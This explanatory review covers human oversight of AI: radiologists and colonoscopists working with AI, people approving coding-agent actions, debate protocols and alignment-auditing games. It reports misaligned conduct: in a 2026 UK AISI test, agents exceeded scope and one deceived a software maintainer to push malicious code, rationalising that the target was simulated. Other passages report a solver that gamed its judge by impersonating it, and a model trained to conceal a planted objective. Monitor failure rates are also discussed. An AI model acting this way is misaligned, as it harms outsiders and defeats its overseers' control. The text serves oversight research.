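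The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, so many of the extra cancers would probably have been found more than two years later, or never, without AI. Early treatment may save lives in the first case but is unnecessary in the second. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and they were mainly the small ones, not yet in the lymph nodes, that screening is meant to find. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die.

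MASAI tested one AI system in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, warns that the accuracy of such systems varies so much between studies that a new programme should check its system locally before relying on it.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who catches enough errors at first may catch fewer after getting used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a decline at four colonoscopy centres in Poland that began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. They examined only procedures that doctors performed without AI, 795 before its introduction and 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

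The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports the difference as 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The centres randomly assigned later procedures to be done with or without AI, so doctors were not saving the AI for harder patients. But the study compares two periods, and something else may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The study covered about seven months, which seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have been paying less attention because they had come to expect a prompt from the AI. Whether doctors lost skill or became less attentive hardly matters to a patient whose doctor is working without AI that day, but it would affect the remedy,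 since attention is probably easier to restore than skill.

Other evidence suggests that working with AI does not erode doctors' skills. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results a reassuring signal. An AI that marks polyps a doctor had overlooked could plausibly teach the doctor to find them. The question is open, and a hospital could investigate it by having its doctors work without AI on a random sample of days and tracking what they find.

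### The legal risk of overruling an AI

A doctor deciding whether to overrule an AI may also worry about being sued. Bernstein and colleagues gave mock jurors malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed something serious. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that when an AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. Jurors were less likely to do so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

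In these cases the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm and orders an unnecessary scan is much less likely to end up in court, so the legally safest course is to follow up every alarm. Radiologists who do this never overrule a correct alarm, but they also catch none of the false ones. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and frightens patients.

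Fewer of the mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI makes mistakes. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a related study in which mock jurors favoured the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice. These juries were simulated, and there are few precedents to compare their verdicts with. Without waiting for more precedents, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

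A liability shield would make it safer for doctors to overrule an AI, but depending on its wording, it might also make it safer for them to follow one without thinking. Rules that protect doctors who record their reasons for disagreeing would be better targeted.

### Why the results differ

Part of the contrast between MASAI and the laboratory experiments comes from what the researchers compared. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish two standards for successful oversight: the doctor and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the doctor alone. MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI support, and those with support did well. In no group did the AI decide alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. In Everett's study, clinicians who used AI also did better than unaided clinicians. The AI alone had the highest average score,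 but not by a statistically significant margin.

The AI systems also differed. Transpara was a working product, and the trial measured how it performed in ordinary use. Dratsch's radiologists also looked at mammograms, but 30% of the later suggestions were deliberately wrong. The two results are compatible, because radiologists may benefit from a system that works well and still fail to protect patients when it breaks. MASAI provides little evidence about such failures, and its workflow is vulnerable to them. If a fault gave low scores to images with cancer, those images would lose both their second radiologist and the marks on suspicious areas.

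The workflow's strength is that it relies mainly on radiologists' training in reading images rather than on their ability to judge the AI. The AI's score is used to direct extra attention to the riskiest images. Other screening programmes go further in separating the radiologists' judgements from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A low AI score therefore couldn't lead them to dismiss a suspicion, but a high score could send the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had chosen it.

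Separate judgements also make a malfunction easier to detect, though not necessarily for the doctor. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they will disagree in about 26 of every 100 cases. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree in about 44. Most of the heart-sound participants never noticed such a drop, but a hospital that recorded each doctor's first verdict could have a computer count the disagreements and raise an alarm within a hundred or so cases. The count would not show whether the doctor or the AI had got worse, so somebody would have to investigate.

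## People approving the actions of AI agents

Unlike a diagnostic AI, which advises a doctor, an agent acts on its own, so developers often make it ask a person for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. This works poorly when requests are frequent and almost all harmless, because people come to approve them out of habit. Approval probably works better when it is limited to a few actions with serious consequences, provided that developers can reliably identify them.

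### What an approval request looks like

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked by default for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. It showed the user the proposed action, which the user could approve or reject.

Judging a request can take much longer than approving it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A user asked to approve this would see a delete command and the name of a job, and would have to look the job up to make sure it wasn't a colleague's.

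According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. Reviewing 200 requests a day would take 33 minutes at ten seconds each. At a minute each, it would take three hours and 20 minutes, using up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### How often users approve

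Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are presumably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they are evidently willing to refuse when a request seems worth reading.

Many users have turned off at least some of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Experience seems to encourage this. In jc-aiwiki's summary of an earlier Anthropic study, full automatic approval rises from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. Interruptions also rise, from 5% to about 9%, which suggests that experienced users check individual actions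 less but watch the work and step in more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that part of the shift may come from users changing the default settings because they prefer more independence.

To find out how many dangerous commands get past people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, only slightly above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject.

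Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic alternative, a language model that checks whether each action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. This classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making automatic checking the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and developers may read more carefully when their own database is at risk. Even so, the catch rate would have to be several times higher than 13.6% for human approval to be a dependable safeguard.

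### Looking for something that is almost never there

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it is best known from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner on each image and to want stronger evidence before they report a target. Both habits save effort when most images contain no target. Unlike automation bias, the prevalence effect can arise without a machine recommending an answer.

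Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. The person approving them would see a harmful request about once every ten working days, or 22 times in a year of 220 working days. That person would stop three of the 22 at the testers' overall catch rate, or one at the testers' rate after 50 prompts.

The reviewer would also learn little from experience. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests turns down 60 in those ten days, and at most one of those is harmful. A harmful request that the reviewer approves may cause damage weeks later or somewhere the reviewer never looks.

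Anthropic's experiment can't show how much of the testers' decline was due to the prevalence effect. The testers had seen only ordinary prompts before the dangerous one, so their expectations, tiredness and habit of clicking all changed together. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a break may relieve tiredness but won't make harmful requests more common.

### The UK test of July 2026

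In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran an evaluation in which no one approved the agents' individual actions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

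In 10 of the runs, investigators found 19 actions that were outside the scope of the test and directed at real people and organisations. Two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer.

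The maintainer refused the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned the maintainer about it. The refusal came at the last step before the code would have been merged. It protected the project and everyone who might have installed the altered software, but it had no effect on the other runs.

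On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general monitoring for suspicious network traffic automatically flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July. Nobody had built a monitor to follow the evaluation itself, though one might have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

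The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it called the margin between failure and success narrow in several cases because the outcome had depended on people's vigilance. No technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. The maintainer had no duty to protect a government test, and the student was a volunteer. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring."

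The institute and Anthropic each published a follow-up in October 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the agent's notes, saying or suggesting that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, although when asked separately it usually answered that this would harm a real person. They concluded that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", giving poor arguments that the target was simulated because that conclusion let it continue the task.

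In a wider set of simulated scenarios, six of eight models at least sometimes attempted an attack of this kind on an outsider. Newer Claude models attempted one much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had really improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and that the two follow-ups give different explanations for the newer models' behaviour, one being better training and the other awareness of being tested.

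Motivated reasoning is a problem for anyone who relies on an agent's explanations when deciding whether to approve its actions, because the agent may argue confidently that an action is harmless. Anthropic therefore designed its classifier to read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

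Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of today's agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them, a problem they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Users want an AI agent to finish their work but must also check its actions, so every careful check delays their own project. The agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. Users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent now does the work, users also get less practice at it and lose track of the project, which leaves them less able to judge its next request for approval.

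The last step in the argument is a feedback loop between users' approvals and training. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge agents partly by whether users approve of the agents' actions. Tired users are more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, training will favour such summaries, and users will have even less reason to look closely.

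Anthropic's figures fit the first part of this argument well. The claim about lost skill has weaker support, because the testers' catch rate fell within a single session, too quickly for them to have forgotten how to spot a dangerous command. Evidence from colonoscopy is mixed on whether doctors lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possible outcome. The paper recommends checking approvals against a separate measure of users' attention, which could help developers avoid the loop.

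Mitchell and colleagues also reply to critics who expect people to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan of many steps is under way. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is some evidence for the critics, since these users seem to have found another way of supervising, though it may not be safer because an interruption can come after the damage. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has yet demonstrated such models. The July incident supports this answer, since AISI had thought it unnecessary to tell models with alignment training not to deceive outsiders.

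Their remedies include:

- friction, such as having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- bounded autonomy, meaning fixed limits on what the agent may do without asking;
- batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together;
- canaries, which are known errors planted in the agent's output to test whether the user notices;
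- enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI;
- separation of roles, so that the person who approves an action does not benefit from its approval.

Breaks might restore a tired reviewer to the level of a fresh one, but even early in a session the testers missed five dangerous commands in six. Recording a verdict first did not protect the physicians who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI. Canaries would at least let an organisation measure its own staff's catch rate, much as planted threats do for airport screeners. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. Separating the roles is hard for a programmer working alone, but the maintainer in July was in that position and had nothing to gain from the agent's success.

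### Asking only about consequential actions

Another view is that people should approve only a few consequential actions and leave the rest to automatic checks. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this view, since bounded autonomy is a version of it, but they don't think any single remedy is enough.

The main advantage of a filter is that it can make harmful requests a much larger share of those a person sees. In a test on Anthropic's own traffic, the company's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also missed 17% of a set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the example of 2,000 requests with one harmful one, a filter with those error rates would send the person about eight harmless requests and, 83% of the time, the harmful one. The person would make about nine decisions in ten working days instead of 2,000, and about one in eleven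 of the requests would be harmful. The person would need to catch only 16% of the harmful requests they received to match the 13.6% that the testers caught by seeing everything.

Anthropic's auto mode, the default since August for individual and team users, usually has a classifier approve actions instead of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. A wrongly blocked action therefore usually leads to only one retry, which is far less harmful than wrongly overturning a diagnosis.

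The weakness is that nobody reviews the actions the filter misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The user could quickly have confirmed whether they consented, which suggests that a filter should prompt the user whenever an action is dangerous and consent is unclear. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

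The level of detail at which people review actions also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in one command, while an operator who sees every command may miss the one that matters. The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that people engage with them, but many of those rejections may reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern.

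It can be easier to decide which actions need approval when the boundary of a task is clear. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automatic checking for all coding work but returns to manual review for work that affects other teams. AISI could have set a similar rule in July. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and requiring approval before they posted publicly or contacted strangers would have interrupted few legitimate runs. The institute has chosen tighter controls on internet access, together with monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. These measures don't require a person to be paying attention at the right moment, but someone still has to decide in advance what counts as out of scope.

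## Debate between AI systems as an aid to human judges

A programmer who reads a command carefully can usually tell whether it is dangerous, but other work is too long to read or takes more skill to check than the reader has. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. The problem arises in training as well as in use, because a model trained on human feedback can learn to produce flaws that its judges don't notice.

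Debate is one proposed way to help people judge questions they could not settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which is right. In experiments, judges have usually done better with a debate than with a single AI arguing for an assigned answer. They have clearly done better than judges with no help mainly when the debaters could see evidence that the judge could not.

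### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can use the answers without running the debates.

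"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a person should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The dispute now depends on whether the passport can arrive in time, so the judge doesn't have to compare beaches, prices and climates.

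The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, honesty is the best way to win. They think it needs to be tested, and it may hold for some kinds of question but not others.

Debate could save a judge most of the work of checking a long calculation. Suppose Alice presents the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, one of which is false. The later steps are done correctly but start from a wrong value, so the result is wrong too. Bob disputes it, and Alice must state the value she had after step 512. If Bob accepts that value, the false step is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first. Alice then gives the value at the middle of the disputed half, and they repeat this until, after ten halvings, one step is left. The debaters agree on the value going into that step but disagree about what comes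 out, and the judge checks only that step.

A calculation of a million steps would need only 20 halvings. Bob can't win by lying, because if Alice's calculation is sound, he ends up disputing a correct step. The method is meant for arguments whose steps need human judgement, since a computer could check every step of real arithmetic without a debate.

### The complexity result and its assumptions

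Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions alone. If one AI supplies evidence for its answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. With a debate, the judge can settle every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer takes. One such problem is working out who would win a turn-limited game of Go if both sides played perfectly.

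The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters play optimally, meaning each always finds the best possible statement, no matter how much computing that takes. In the 1,024-step example, Bob must know the right value at every midpoint. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach this limit.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) weakened the assumption by designing debates in which the honest side can win with limited computing power. However, these debates require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version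 is short.

### Tests with hidden evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human judges, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model argued for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story.

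The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, and with a baseline in which judges saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The human score is close to the 89% that people achieve on such questions when they can read the story. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The result for debaters is encouraging because training would push them to become more persuasive.

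Much of debate's benefit probably came from the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the text, whereas a future AI might reason better than its judge.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were language models, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But on text questions where the judge saw everything, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. When the debaters had an article that was hidden from the judge, letting the judge read it worked better than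 any debate.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and a judge who always believes it scores 50%. They also looked at cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges accepted a lone consultant's choice about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones, the same trade-off a doctor faces when reviewing a diagnostic AI.

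### When the debaters are much more capable

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight weakens as the overseen system becomes more capable relative to its overseer. Language models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. The researchers rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player with a 400-point lead is favored ten to one.

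The researchers estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, given a gap of 400 points in general ability and a chain of intermediate models that each oversee the next. The corresponding estimates were 13.5% for Mafia (a game about finding a hidden traitor), 10.0% for spotting sabotaged code, and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. All four fall further as the gap grows.

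Debate appears to work much better than the other methods, but a judge choosing at random between two answers would be right half the time. On one set of questions, stronger models were better judges but not more successful debaters, so a better judge should help. On another set, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters oppose each other, although advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

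### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text to quote from. In the basic debate condition, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

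Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant improvement. Among people who heard from a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Final accuracy with debate was still modest. The percentages imply that 53 of about 92 judges ended up right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from 47% to 67%. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy.

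An earlier study with human judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), tested debate on disputed statements about COVID-19. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for judges with mainstream views but by only 4.7% for sceptics, who had more to correct.

Having an opposing debater seems to matter a great deal. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued with people one to one. When people were unsure of the answer, the models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. True claims were more persuasive only among people who were already confident of the truth. People who consult an AI are often unsure, so any advantage for the truth would have to come from the opposing debater.

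### AI judges and training

Results with AI judges are mixed. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance. Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that showing the judge only the debaters' answers worked at least as well as either method.

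Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) then had more success with a different format. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solved a programming or logic problem and a critic said whether it agreed. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairings, the judge also checked less once the critic had spoken, much as people do under automation bias. After adding mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they concluded that the judge must be above a certain level of ability for debate to help. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that for weaker judges, AI systems should work together to reduce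 a disagreement to a simpler point the judge can verify.

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. These findings fit poorly with the theory, because the power of the complexity result comes from having many rounds. Present-day debaters may not be using the extra rounds to narrow the dispute.

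All these experiments used finished models, while the original proposal was to train models by debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions, and used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

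With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the last two. More importantly, the solver's accuracy held up as training continued, which matters because a developer who can't measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop.

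The researchers had to give the critic a word limit, because otherwise it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often believed them, though a round of rebuttal fixed much of this problem. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

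In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose that in the 1,024-step example Bob is sure the result is wrong but can't work out any of the values in between. He has to guess at each halving, and the chance of ten right guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024. If he guesses wrong even once, the debate ends at a correct step, and the judge sides with Alice.

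A debater can easily construct a flawed argument in which neither side can locate the flaw. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors, and there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to factor a product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that such a product is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. She and her opponent, Bob, both know that the argument is flawed, but neither can say which range contains a factor. The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because he could say that about a sound argument too.

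### Asking for probabilities instead

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her case into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
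4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities are, but only if she has named the direction of the error correctly.

In a case with 100 subclaims, exactly one may be false without anyone knowing which. Bob can then give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and still say that the case as a whole fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing. If Bob had to identify the false subclaim, he would fail 99 times in 100.

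Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always hold a dishonest Alice to a low reward with computing power comparable to hers. "Comparable" here means that Bob may need more than Alice by a factor that grows very fast with the number of subclaims at each level. For q subclaims, the factor includes q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two and more than ten billion for ten, so a practical debate would have to split each claim into only a few parts.

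An honest Alice can be sure of winning only under two further assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim that her argument could lead to. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ.

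If two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most did, so a 1% chance of error in each study makes the claim wrong at most 4% of the time. If an argument needs all of its 100 subclaims, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong every time, because exactly one subclaim could be false each time. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are sound. This is safer than accepting unsound ones, but it makes the method less useful for reasoning in which every step is essential.

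The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks with depth. With ρ = 4 and ten levels of subclaims below the original question, it is 1/4^11, or about one four-millionth of the largest reward in the final round. A signal that small might be too weak to affect training. The guarantee has also needed correction, because an early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the present authors found the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

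### Questions whose answers no one can look up

Researchers have tested debate on questions with known answers so that they can score the judges. In their training study, Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

A good substitute would be questions whose answers will be known later, such as whether a scientific result will replicate or whether a large program contains a serious fault that experts will find after months of work. Human judges who see a debate should be compared with people who have the same material and time but no debate, and with people who read a single critique, because debate has had the most trouble beating those baselines.

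Tests of debate should use debaters trained extensively to win, including some with a flaw to hide. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) provides a useful design for part of such a test. It describes a planned study in which 400 people would judge debates, and in some of these one side would exploit a known weakness in judges, such as a liking for jargon or long answers. The main result should be how often judges catch wrong answers, measured again with each stronger generation of debaters. If that rate held steady as the gap between the debaters' and judges' abilities widened, it would be much better evidence for debate than a high score against today's models.

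The prover-estimator protocol might also make it possible to measure Alice's accuracy without an answer key. If the protocol's assumptions hold, Alice can earn a high average reward against a well-trained Bob only when most of her answers are right. Researchers could use questions with known answers to test whether her reward tracks her accuracy, including when she is trying to deceive. If it does, a high reward would be a reason to trust her answers to questions that nobody can check.

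## Searching a model for an objective planted in it

In an alignment audit, auditors search a model for goals or behaviours that its developers did not intend. If they find nothing, they can't tell from that result whether the model is sound or they missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and others try to find it. The first team knows the objective, so it can measure how often the others find it.

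Auditors have found the planted objective in a fair share of these games. But their success varies greatly with how the objective was planted, so nobody can yet say how often an audit would catch an objective that arose by accident.

### Anthropic's 2025 game

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

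*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal why. To win, auditors had to find the common cause of these habits.

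Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the planted objective, using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show which mattered more.

### Sparse autoencoders

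The main interpretability tool in the game was the sparse autoencoder. At each point in a text, a layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of activations, x, which a person can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

W_e and W_d are tables of weights, b_e and b_d are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

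‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the entries of f, and λ sets the weight of that sum. Because the sum penalizes every active entry, the network learns to describe each activation with only a few entries instead of spreading the information across all of them. Researchers usually fix the length of each column of W_d, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_d.

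Each entry of f is called a feature, and the matching column of W_d is the pattern that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. Training doesn't name the features. To label one, a person or a language model reads the texts on which the feature is most active and describes what they have in common. A feature that is most active on brownie and truffle recipes might be labelled "chocolate". The label is a guess based on those texts and may not fit others on which the feature is less active.

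Anthropic got clearer evidence of the tool's contribution by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game repeatedly without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone won 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning.

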